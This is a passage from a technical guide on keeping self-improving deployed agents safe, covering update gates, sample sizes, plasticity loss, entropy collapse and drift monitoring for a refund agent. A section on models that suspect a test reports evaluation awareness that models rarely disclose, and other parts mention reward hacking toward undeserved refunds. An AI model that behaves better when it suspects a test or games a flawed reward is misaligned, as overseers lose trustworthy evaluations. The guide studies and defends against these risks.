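Hamm and Zhang also ran the puzzle experiment starting from a basic prompt, with 15 runs for each of five acceptance rules. Under the two rules that did not check categories separately, 13 of the 30 runs at some point used a prompt that scored more than 20 points below the starting prompt in at least one category. In one run, a single rewrite raised the average from 39 to 61 per cent while geometry fell from 29 to 8 per cent. All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed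 them. A deployed agent, however, would already have used the bad prompts to serve customers.

No such loss occurred in the 30 runs anchored to the starting prompt or the best score. None occurred in 15 runs anchored to the current prompt either, but these accepted only about four rewrites each, too few for small losses to build up. In simulations with 300 decisions and strong conflict between categories, however, 20 to 58 per cent of runs anchored to the current version lost a category, compared with under 1 per cent for either of the other two anchors.

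### How many test claims the shop needs

The table above assumes that the shop knows each score exactly. In practice, it has to estimate the scores from a sample of claims. Hamm and Zhang's limit on the error in each category is

ε = √[ln(2Km/δ) / (2n)],

where K is the number of categories, m is the number of versions tested, n is the number of items per category, and δ is the chance that any of the scores is off by more than ε. For two categories, two versions and a 1 per cent chance of error, ln(2 × 2 × 2/0.01) is about 6.68. To measure every score to within 2 points, the shop needs

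n = 6.68 / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 8,400 claims per category.

Even this is too few for the updates in the table. With a tolerance of 2 points and an error of 2 points, the guarantee allows a category to fall by 6 points. The measured gain in the average could be off by 2.5 points, so the margin needed to rule out chance would be larger than the 1-point gain each update offers. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 53,000 claims per category, but the shop receives only 52,000 claims of all kinds in a year.

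The shop needs far fewer test claims if it reuses a hidden set, provided that the people and programs writing updates learn nothing from it except whether each update passed. Suppose the shop makes 52 decisions in a year, accepts at most ten updates, and wants 2-point precision with a 1 per cent chance of error over the whole year. Using fresh claims for every decision would take about 690,000 per category. Under Hamm and Zhang's bound for reused data, one set of about 63,000 is enough. The bound would no longer apply if the shop also published the scores or showed the agent which claims it got wrong.

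These formulas are deliberately conservative. In their simulations, Hamm and Zhang also tried a margin of two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). With 1,200 items per category, the loop improved almost as much as it would have with exact scores. The guarantee no longer holds at that margin, but it is more realistic for a shop this size. Combining several small updates before testing would also help, because detecting a gain four times as large takes only a sixteenth as many claims.

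### Counting wins and losses

The shop can also learn more from the same claims by comparing how the two versions handle each one. SAGE counts a win when the edited agent solves an item that the current one misses, and a loss when the reverse happens. It ignores items that both solve or both miss. Five wins and three losses are weak evidence that the edit helped, because eight fair coin tosses produce at least five heads 36 per cent of the time. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only 0.4 per cent of the time.

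SAGE accepts an edit if the wins outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain and the edit breaks no more than a set share of the items already solved. The operator can also weight losses more heavily than wins. This makes sense for a refund agent, since customers rely on what already works.

SAGE broke a smaller share of solved items than the average-score rule in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same share in the other. Its final scores were higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing item by item accounted for 6.20 points of that gain, and the statistical test added the rest. With DeepSeek-V4 on questions about office documents, SAGE cut the share of solved items that edits broke from 42.8 per cent to zero and raised the final score from 32.9 to 45.1.

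SAGE therefore rejected harmful edits without hindering the agents. But it reuses its validation items and compares each edit only with the current version, so it does not limit the losses that can build up over many edits. The shop could limit these losses by also comparing each edit with the launch version.

### One error budget for many tests

Even a reliable test gives some wrong results if the shop runs it often enough. Suppose each weekly test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a useless update. If all 52 updates in a year were useless, the shop would have a 93 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

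Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine shares one error budget among all the tests. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which would change itself only after formally proving that the change was useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. In one version, the chance of error allowed for test number k is

α(k) = δ / [k(k + 1)].

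With a total error budget δ of 5 per cent, the first test may use 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. These amounts never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests are run, so the chance of ever accepting an update that is no better than the version it replaces is at most 5 per cent.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. A quick check on eight tasks let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine let none through and reached a slightly better final result, but used about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A rule that tested each change separately at 5 per cent also let none through, with fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. The improvement here therefore came from more thorough testing, and the shared budget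 added nothing measurable.

In a small trial with an image classifier, the first update raised accuracy by 11.9 points on the confirmation images, and the gate accepted it. The second update had gained 0.43 points on the data that the developers used to select it. On 25,000 confirmation draws, however, it beat the earlier version 401 times and lost to it 405 times, so the gate kept the earlier version.

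Operators often want to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly increases the chance of accepting an update that is no better than the current version. An anytime-valid test avoids this problem and can be based on an imaginary bet. The shop starts with €1 and stakes half its money on the update at every comparison. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the update is no better than the current version, the chance that the money ever reaches €20 is at most 5 per cent. The shop can therefore check after every claim and accept the update once it has €20, which takes at least eight wins.

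In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds an agent around such tests. For each decision, the system records the verdict and how much of the error budget it has used, so an auditor can check the whole run later. But Sengupta left the gate for changes to the agent's prompts and tools out of the live coding experiments because it took too long, so the agent's good results there are not evidence that this gate works. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent's own updates change the data that later tests use.

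### Test labels that follow the current rules

A gate also depends on correct answers for its test cases. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates a lender whose software flags suspicious clients for review. When the rules change, the software flags too many people. Analysts check every flagged client but only 5 per cent of those the software clears, so they see nearly all the unnecessary flags but few of the clients it should have flagged and didn't.

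Without a proper gate, the software accepted any change that reduced the visible errors. It accepted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10 per cent of the clients it should have flagged. A gate that tested changes on fully labelled past cases accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, none of them harmful. The refund shop similarly fails to see undeserved payments.

Labels can also go out of date. When Akhtyamov's gate used labels from before the rule change, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. So if the refund shop extends its return period, it has to relabel its hidden claims before testing the update that applies the new rule.

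The simulation used simple programs in place of language models. Akhtyamov also tested for harm on cases from the same source as the gate's test cases, so finding none is weak evidence of safety. The comparison with the ungated version is more informative.

### Rejected improvements and stalled loops

Every gate that rejects harmful updates will reject some good ones. In the puzzle experiment, the average-score rule gained 44 points, compared with 37 for the rule anchored to the starting prompt and 34 for the one anchored to the best score. Learning can stop when every available update makes some category worse by more than the tolerance allows. A large margin can also stop it. When Hamm and Zhang ran simulations with 100 items per category and a margin that met the conditions of their proofs, the gate accepted one edit in 18,000 runs.

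Under an error budget, each test is stricter than the last. Wu and colleagues calculated that a real improvement of a certain size had a 29 per cent chance of passing a test with a 5 per cent error allowance, but only a 5 per cent chance under the allowance for the tenth test. The shop should first use other data to discard weak updates, so that it runs fewer tests under the budget.

A tolerance can be too tight for an agent's randomness. In Akhtyamov's hardest case, a tolerance of 0.5 per cent blocked the correct fix in five of ten runs because random errors looked like damage from the update. Raising it to 1 per cent allowed the fix in all ten runs without letting anything harmful through.

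Testing also takes time and money. Running an agent with Tayebati and colleagues' system cost 1.72 times as much as running it without, including the cost of writing and repairing rules, and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. The refund shop can run its tests overnight, so the delay matters less than it would for an agent that learns during a conversation.

### Harm outside the tested categories

All these guarantees cover only what the tests measure, so an update that passes can still do harm elsewhere. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a coding agent learned short instructions from nine families of programming task, such as sorting problems. The gate tested each instruction on the current family and earlier ones, but could not test it on families that had not appeared yet. When the agent applied accepted instructions to every task, its average score was 0.713, lower than the 0.775 of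 an agent that never learned. When it used each instruction only for the family that had produced it, the score rose to 0.816.

In a larger experiment with this restriction, the agent accepted 63 instructions over 27 runs, and the researchers observed no harm from any of them. The refund shop can likewise store a lesson about lost parcels so that the agent retrieves it only for those cases. This also gives a stalled loop more updates it can accept, because an update no longer has to suit every category.

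Updates can also do harm in combination. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the learning agent began 1.7 points ahead of an agent without the system and finished 1.6 points behind. Over the run, its active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate individually. The researchers suspect that the rules competed for the model's attention or conflicted with each other. Their system retested the full set of rules, but only on stored failures, so it missed a small decline across many ordinary tasks.

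Hamm and Zhang also warn that tests can miss the loss of a backup safeguard. Suppose the refund agent's instructions tell it not to pay twice for one order, and the payment function also blocks a second payment. If an update removes the instruction, test scores stay the same because the function still blocks the payment. If a programmer later changes the function so that it no longer does, nothing stops the agent from paying twice. The shop should therefore keep a list of safeguards and test each one with the others switched off.

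### Models that suspect a test

Keeping the test claims hidden stops an agent from learning the answers, but the agent may still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A good result is harder to interpret when the agent suspects a test, even though suspicion alone does not prove that it changed its behaviour.

Reading the model's output may not settle the question. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, describes earlier tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down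 from 11 per cent.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past claims, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and recorded replies from the real tools. It can also compare an update's results in the hidden tests with its results in the trial on customers. Suppose an update refuses 95 per cent of improper claims in the tests, but auditors find that it refuses only 85 per cent in the trial. If the launch version shows no such gap on claims from the same period, the update may be behaving differently under test. The shop would need to audit about 50 to 60 improper claims to detect a gap of this size reliably. Collecting them would take about four weeks if the trial covers 5 per cent of customers, or one week if it covers 20 per cent.

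## Recognising a plateau and getting learning going again

An update can pass every test without making the agent noticeably better. In the earlier example of a plateau, the agent stayed at 870 correct decisions out of 1,000, compared with 950 for experienced staff, because it never asked for tracking numbers. The cause is usually harder to see, and a fix for one cause may not work for another.

### Slow progress, true ceilings and hidden forgetting

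A score that looks flat may still be rising slowly. If auditors mark 200 claims a week, chance typically moves the score by about 2.4 percentage points, enough to hide a gain of half a point a week. After ten weeks that gain would add up to 5 points and be much easier to see.

The agent may also have reached the best result possible with its information and tools. To check, the shop can ask experienced staff to decide a sample of claims using only what the agent sees, without phoning the courier if the agent cannot. If they also get about 87 per cent right, more training is unlikely to help, but a new tool might. Errors in the marks also limit the agent's measured score. If two auditors working separately disagree on 4 per cent of claims, each is probably wrong on about 2 per cent, so even a perfect agent would score only about 98 per cent.

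Sometimes the agent is learning, but forgetting cancels out the gains. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate the two effects:

change in average score = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

The attained gain is the average rise from each item's launch score to its best score so far. The unrecovered loss is the average fall from that best score to the current one. Suppose the refund agent handles equal numbers of cracked goods and lost parcels. On cracked goods, it started at 90 per cent, reached 96 and is now at 88. On lost parcels, it started at 84, reached 88 and is now at 86. Its average score is 87 per cent, the same as at launch, but its attained gain and unrecovered loss are both 5 points. The shop needs large samples to calculate these measures, because the best of several noisy scores is often a lucky one.

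| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | The remaining mistakes involve missing information or disputed rules | Staff decide the same claims with only the agent's information |
| Forgetting cancels out gains | Categories rise and fall while the average stays flat | Compare each category's current score with its best |
| The network has lost its ability to learn | New material takes longer to learn than it did at launch | Train copies of the launch version and the current version on the same new task |
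| Exploration has collapsed | Repeated attempts at a claim are nearly identical | Generate 64 replies to each failed claim and see whether any is right |
| The data confirm the agent's habits | Some permitted actions hardly appear in recent records | Have the agent try them on a small random sample of claims |

Learning can also stall because the acceptance gate rejects every update, or because retraining or competition with other learners has settled on a stable but poor outcome, as described earlier.

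Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a reinforcement learner's behaviour affects the data it gets, so poor results could come from uninformative data or from a network that cannot learn. The two are easy to confuse, but training two copies of the learner on identical data removes the ambiguity.

### When a network can no longer learn

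Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new material, whereas forgetting affects old material. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it with Continual ImageNet, a long series of tasks made from photographs in 1,000 classes. In each task, a network learns to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It trains on 1,200 images, takes a test on 200 others and moves on to another pair. The tasks do not get harder, so falling scores mean the network is learning less well.

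With standard training, networks were up to 88 per cent accurate on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple patterns. These results are averages over 30 runs, and the drop was severe across a wide range of settings.

In a second experiment, an image classifier was given five new classes at a time until it had 100, and kept training on the old ones. Telling more classes apart is harder, so the researchers compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The classifier that kept learning did better at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and its final accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

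Plasticity can fail even in an unchanging environment. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. First, more of their units were dead. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and it is dead if this happens for every example. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the error, so training doesn't change them. In one test, up to 25 per cent of units died over 800 tasks. The networks' weights also grew, which tends to slow learning, and their units became more alike. These changes only partly explain plasticity loss, because a technique called dropout made it worse without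 making any of them worse.

### Continual backpropagation and resets

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how to change a network's weights. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps after each update:

1. Estimate how useful each unit is with the running average u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × W, where h is the unit's output and W is the total size of its outgoing weights.
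2. Among units above a minimum age, select a tiny fraction with the lowest u.
3. Give these units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so that they do not disturb what the network already does.
4. Protect them from replacement until they have had time to become useful.

This replaced about one unit every 200 updates in the classifier's 512-unit last layer and eliminated the classifier's loss of plasticity. With the same change and a slight penalty on large weights, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps. The penalty alone helped in many tests, but it kept the robot's weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour.

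A simpler remedy is to periodically reset part or all of a network to random weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how a learner that reuses stored experience trains most often on its earliest data and can overfit to them. A reset addresses this by letting the learner relearn from the whole collection. Its performance drops while it relearns, so an operator should reset a copy and keep the old version in service.

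### Evidence from large language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

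Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. The researchers estimate that the amount of training before the decline begins is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.83, so a model twice the size can train on about 77 per cent more tokens before it slows. For a model with a billion weights, their formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

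At 2,000 tokens per conversation, the refund shop would need more than 17,000 years to collect that much text. But the agent's developer may have trained it on trillions of tokens before release, and these experiments did not use reinforcement learning. The shop should therefore test its own agent. It could train copies of the launch version and the current version on the same 500 warranty claims, a task new to both, and compare how fast they improve. Inspecting the network is a poor substitute, because none of the internal measures tested by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues consistently tracked the decline.

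Much less training can also make a language model hard to improve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to imitate mathematical solutions. They saved one version after two passes through the data and another after 32. The later version scored slightly higher on a mathematics test (15.8 per cent, compared with 15.2) but improved much less when reinforcement learning followed, so an operator who chose between them by accuracy would have picked the wrong one for further training.

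Their remedy is to average the overtrained weights with the base model's, often in equal parts, and then reset the units most responsible for overconfident predictions to their values in the base model. This made reinforcement learning effective again. The refund shop could cause the same problem by training too many times on one set of auditors' corrections.

### When exploration collapses

The overtrained model was hard to improve partly because it had become too certain. Researchers measure uncertainty with entropy,

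H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible actions and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and exp(H) can be read as an effective number of options. The policy described earlier, which refuses 60 per cent of the time, pays 30, hands over 9 and asks for a tracking number 1, has an entropy of 0.93, or about 2.5 options. If refusal rises to 97 per cent and each other action falls to 1, entropy drops to 0.17, or 1.2 options. For language models, researchers usually average the entropy over tokens.

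Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it makes successful actions more likely, and most successes come from actions the agent already favours. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a more certain model explores less, finds fewer new successes and becomes more certain still. A rare action that succeeds raises entropy, but the agent has to try it first.

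Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, trained on mathematics and programming without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Performance R closely followed

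R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and its data. Once entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than b − a. If a is 10 and b is 60, for example, the ceiling is 50 per cent. When entropy has fallen to 0.2, the model already scores 47.8 per cent and has only 2.2 points left to gain. In one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 to within about one point.

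Low entropy matters most for methods such as GRPO, because they learn from differences between attempts at a task, and there are none if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Suppose the refund agent asks for a tracking number 1 per cent of the time. The chance that it asks at least once is 8 per cent in eight attempts at a lost-parcel claim and 47 per cent in 64 attempts. If the rate falls to 0.01 per cent, even 64 attempts give less than a 1 per cent chance. The shop would then do better to supply the right action in a correction or an instruction than to wait for the agent to find it.

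### Remedies for falling entropy, and a dispute

Cui and colleagues limit updates on the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while their KL-Cov method penalises changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the methods, reports that average scores were higher with KL-Cov than with GRPO, by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion weights and by 6.4 points for one with 32 billion.

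For a deployed system, it is especially important that the model can still learn new tasks. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates apps. They also tried the reverse order. Models that had lost most of their entropy in the first stage learned much less in the second than models that had kept it. One of their methods checks entropy after every round and adjusts the training to push it back towards its starting level.

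Petrenko and colleagues also traced some entropy collapses to a numerical fault. Common training software rounds probabilities in a way that limits increases for unlikely actions more than it should. When they corrected the rounding and used a more precise number format, entropy rose in a test where it had previously collapsed. An operator should rule out such faults before redesigning the training.

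Researchers disagree about how much entropy itself matters. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held a model's entropy near its starting level. The model's mathematics score still rose and eventually passed that of a model whose entropy had collapsed, so a model can improve without losing entropy. They also found that the relation between entropy and performance varied widely across benchmarks. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not be universal.

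Neither high nor low entropy reliably predicts whether a model will make progress. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early on and still reached 71.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. A model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and never recovered, because nearly all its attempts were failing and it had almost nothing to learn from.

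Entropy is therefore better as a warning than as a target. Jin and colleagues found that it fell further when the training data were less varied, and faster with extra updates on the same batch. The refund shop trains on one kind of work and may reuse each week's conversations many times, so it should expect some loss of entropy. That loss is not yet a reason to intervene if repeated attempts at difficult claims still produce some right answers.

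### Data that confirm a habit

A learner can also get stuck because it stops collecting evidence that would change its estimates. Suppose the refund agent can handle a dispute in two ways, one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 70 per cent. It tries each once, then always uses the one with the higher average success rate. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent, the worse approach succeeds and the better one fails. The worse approach then has an average of 100 per cent and the better one has zero. Further failures bring the worse approach's average down towards 50 per cent, but never to zero, so the agent never tries the better approach again.

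The agent corrects an estimate that is too high because it keeps using that approach and sees the failures. An estimate that is too low can last forever, because the agent stops using that approach. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, since every new case involves the worse approach. The 15 per cent figure is a minimum, because a tie after the first two trials can lead to the same result later.

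A small exploration rate fixes this. If the agent picks an approach at random in 5 per cent of cases, half of those picks are the better approach, so that approach gets one trial in every 40 cases. The worse approach's average is near 50 per cent, so the better one needs more successes than failures to overtake it. The better approach starts one failure behind and gains an average of 0.4 per trial (0.7 − 0.3), so it takes about five trials, or 200 cases, to get one success ahead.

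| Learner | Disputes resolved per 1,000, on average |
|---|---|
| Stuck on the worse approach | 500 |
| Exploring 5% of the time, before it switches | 505 |
| Exploring 5% of the time, after it switches | 695 |
| Always using the better approach | 700 |

Once the agent has switched, exploration loses it 5 resolutions per 1,000 disputes. Without exploration, it has at least a 15 per cent chance of losing 200 per 1,000, an average loss of at least 30. Exploration is therefore worthwhile here, but it would do more damage if the random choices included an approach that always failed or did lasting harm. The shop should restrict those choices to actions it has approved for trials, within the loss budget described earlier.

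Trying each approach more often at the start also helps. After ten trials of each, the better approach has a recorded success rate below 50 per cent only about 5 per cent of the time. But if the agent never explored again, it would still miss a later change, such as a courier improving its tracking service.

Language models can lose skills in a similar way. Shen and colleagues recorded the attempts that had scored above average during reinforcement learning, then trained two fresh copies of the original model on them, one in the original order and the other in random order. In all six combinations of model and subject, the copy trained in the original order forgot more, and in five of them it also solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each. Both copies had the same examples, so the order alone caused the difference. As a model changes, the problems it can learn from and the answers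 it practises change too, and it may stop producing a solution it could once produce.

Replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six cases, although single-attempt accuracy rose in three and fell in three. In live reinforcement learning, replay could also reduce forgetting while keeping final accuracy about the same or improving it. The models were small and the problems had fixed answers. Before replaying old successes, the refund shop would have to remove any that no longer follow its rules.

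### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Measures that help an agent keep old skills can make new ones harder to learn, a problem researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. For example, the penalty for moving away from the launch version discouraged useful requests for tracking numbers as much as improper refunds.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more selective penalty, CoKL. It lets the model give correct answers more often but discourages changes in how it chooses among them. Suppose that two responses to a lost parcel count as correct, and that the launch version hands over to an employee 9 per cent of the time and asks for a tracking number 1 per cent of the time. With a strong penalty, training could raise the total from 10 to 90 per cent, but the agent would still hand over nine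 times as often as it asked. That preserves its range of answers, but the shop's employees would have to deal with most lost parcels. The method also depends on a reliable way to tell which answers are correct.

A remedy for a plateau can also restart drift. If the reward is flawed, an agent that has stopped exploring may not have found the flaw yet. More exploration or a weaker penalty helps it find better ways to settle disputes, but also helps it find ways to please customers with undeserved refunds. Restoring the agent's plasticity carries the same risk, because it speeds up the learning of bad behaviour as well as good.

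Resets carry a different risk because continual backpropagation replaces units that have contributed little recently, and some of those units might matter only in rare emergencies. With the running average above, a unit that is inactive for 1,000 updates loses more than 99.99 per cent of its usefulness score. Dohare and colleagues did not test whether this removes safety behaviour. Averaging an agent's weights with those of its base model could also weaken safety training that came after the base model. The shop should therefore treat every remedy as a new update, check the reward again and compare the result with the launch version before release.

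### An order for trying remedies

The shop should start with remedies that are cheap and easy to undo:

1. **Confirm the gap.** Look at ten weeks of results, have staff decide claims with the agent's information, and check the gate's records and the training software for faults. If the agent is at a true ceiling, give it better information or tools, or stop training.
2. **Look for forgetting.** If some categories have fallen from their best scores, replay earlier successes that still follow the rules.
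3. **Tell the agent what it is missing.** If staff know a better action, put it in the instructions or add the necessary tool.
4. **Collect missing evidence.** If nobody knows which action is best, try neglected but approved actions on a small random share of claims. Ask auditors to correct decisions, not just mark them.
5. **Restore variety in training.** Add difficult and unusual claims and train fewer times on each batch. If right answers still become rarer among repeated attempts, use a method that keeps entropy near its launch level.
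6. **Retrain from the launch version.** If the current version learns a new task more slowly than the launch version, train a fresh copy of the launch version on all the data that remain valid.
7. **Change the network last.** Reset units, or average the weights with the base model's, only if a fresh copy is too expensive or also learns poorly. Do this on a copy, and repeat the safety tests in full before it serves any customers.

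## Watching for drift in service and undoing it

An update that passes every test can still go wrong in use, because the shop cannot tell from past claims how customers will react to a new version. It therefore has to keep measuring each version after release and be ready to go back to an earlier one. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies on monitoring AI after deployment. They reported difficulty establishing baselines, setting limits that trigger action and finding correct answers to check against.

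### What to record

For each conversation, the shop should store the agent's decision, the type of customer and claim, the memory notes the agent retrieved, and the version of its weights, prompt and tools. The shop can then compare these records over time.

The first thing to watch is outcomes by group. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and similar creatures too often. When the company sorted replies by the personality that users had chosen, it found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of replies but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. This helped OpenAI trace the problem to a reward that favoured metaphors about such creatures. A similar breakdown could expose harm aimed at 2 per cent of users, but only if the operator's records distinguish those users.

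Refusal and handover rates are available the same day without an audit, much like the falling rate of edits that exposed Composer's excessive questions. An agent can keep its accuracy high by passing more cases to employees. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI in healthcare, warns that monitoring accuracy alone can miss added workload and delays.

Changes in memory need their own record. *Hippo* (2026) reports experiments in which existing memory methods helped agents at first, but as memory grew, they did worse than an agent without memory. One cause was a flawed lesson that the agent kept retrieving. The shop can count the notes added and deleted each week and have someone read the 20 that the agent retrieves most often, which takes about seven minutes at 20 seconds each.

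Finally, the shop can send the agent the same test messages every day and compare the answers. *PRISM* (2026) describes such a system for customer-service chatbots. The system reruns all its tests daily, so it can detect a change within 24 hours, and it drafts a corrected prompt for the operator to review. The test messages have to stay out of the training data, or the agent may learn the answers.

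The people who check the agent can change too. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), eight readers at two British hospital trusts accepted or rejected an AI system's findings on chest X-rays over three months. At one trust, the estimated acceptance rate rose from about 70 to over 80 per cent. The readers may have come to trust the system too much, or they may have learned when it was right. The study had no correct answers to check their decisions against, so it is unclear which happened. For the refund shop's auditors, the known-answer cases described earlier would show the difference.

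### Keeping some customers on the launch version

If the shop keeps a random group of customers on the launch version, it can continuously make the comparison described earlier, which separates drift from change in the world. The comparison can also show that learning is helping even though accuracy has fallen. For example, if the learning agent has gone from 87 to 84 per cent of claims right, but the launch version now gets only 81 per cent right, learning has made up half the loss.

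Tayebati and colleagues found the slow decline described earlier by comparing an agent side by side with an unmodified one. Replaying recent claims through the launch version takes fewer resources, but the customers' recorded replies were to a different agent.

A control group has to be fairly large. If 20 per cent of the shop's customers stay on the launch version, they make 200 claims a week. If the shop audited every claim, it would need about eight weeks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference, but only about a week for the nine-point drop in the earlier ratings example. If learning raises accuracy by three points, the control group also gets about six more wrong decisions a week.

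The launch version can change if it runs on another company's model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers update weights and safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach the model. Both groups would then get worse together, as they would if the world had changed. The fixed probes help distinguish these causes because their messages never change.

| Launch version, live claims | Launch version, fixed probes | Learning version, live claims | Likely cause |
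|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Worse | Learning |
| Worse | Steady | Worse | Change in the world |
| Worse | Changed | Worse | Change in the provider's model |

If the provider has changed the model, the old baseline no longer applies. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending the agent until it has passed new tests and the operator has built a new baseline. That would leave the shop's employees to handle 1,000 claims a week, so the shop should ask the provider, where possible, for a version of the model that won't change.

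### The share of outcomes that changed

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of how far an update changes a system's decisions. The operator runs two consecutive versions on the same requests and sorts each response by outcome, such as answering, declining to answer, handing over or authorising an action. If g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, the drift statistic is

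D = the share of requests for which g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x).

This can reveal changes that average rates hide. If an update changes ten refusals to payments and ten payments to refusals among 1,000 claims, the refusal rate stays the same, but D is 2 per cent. The shop also gets a list of the 20 changed claims to inspect.

The shop should also compute D against the launch version, because the weekly D does not show whether changes accumulate. Suppose each of ten weekly updates changes the outcomes of 20 claims in 1,000, so that the weekly D is always 2 per cent. After ten weeks, the agent would differ from the launch version on 200 claims, or 20 per cent, if every update affected different claims, but would match it exactly if every second update reversed the one before.

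D does not show whether a change was for the better. As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, it also misses changes within one type of outcome. For example, it treats a €40 refund and a €90 refund as the same outcome because both are payments. They recommend scoring correctness separately. If the return period changes and neither version reflects the change, both make the same mistakes and D is zero.

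Random variation can raise D without any update. If an agent pays a certain claim 90 per cent of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The shop should therefore first compare two sets of runs from the same version. Abbas and colleagues proposed the statistic in a conceptual paper and did not test how well it detects harmful drift.

### An alarm that adds up small changes

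A small but lasting change is easy to miss among daily ups and downs. A cumulative-sum alarm detects it by adding up each day's excess. Consider a larger retailer whose auditors check 400 refunds a day and normally find that 1.0 per cent are improper. It wants to know if the rate rises to 1.5 per cent, so it measures the excess over the midpoint, 1.25 per cent:

S ← max(0, S + today's percentage − 1.25).

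On a normal day, the sum tends to fall, but it never goes below zero. Once the rate reaches 1.5 per cent, the sum grows by 0.25 a day on average, so an alarm set at 2.0 sounds around day eight. The exact day varies because chance typically moves the daily percentage by about 0.5 points.

The retailer could instead set a limit for each day's figure. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, a standard daily limit takes about 44 days to detect a rise of this size and gives a false alarm every 370 days. A cumulative-sum alarm set at 2.5 would take about 10 days and give a false alarm every 465 days. The daily limit detects sudden, large jumps slightly faster, so operators often use both.

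A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These are approximate averages for the retailer, if it watches only for rises:

| Alarm level | Days to detect the rise | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 25 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 175 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 1,000 |

The rise adds two improper refunds a day. Raising the alarm threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 therefore allows about eight more improper refunds each time the rate rises, but avoids nearly two needless investigations a year. That is worthwhile for kettle refunds, but would not be for leaks of private data.

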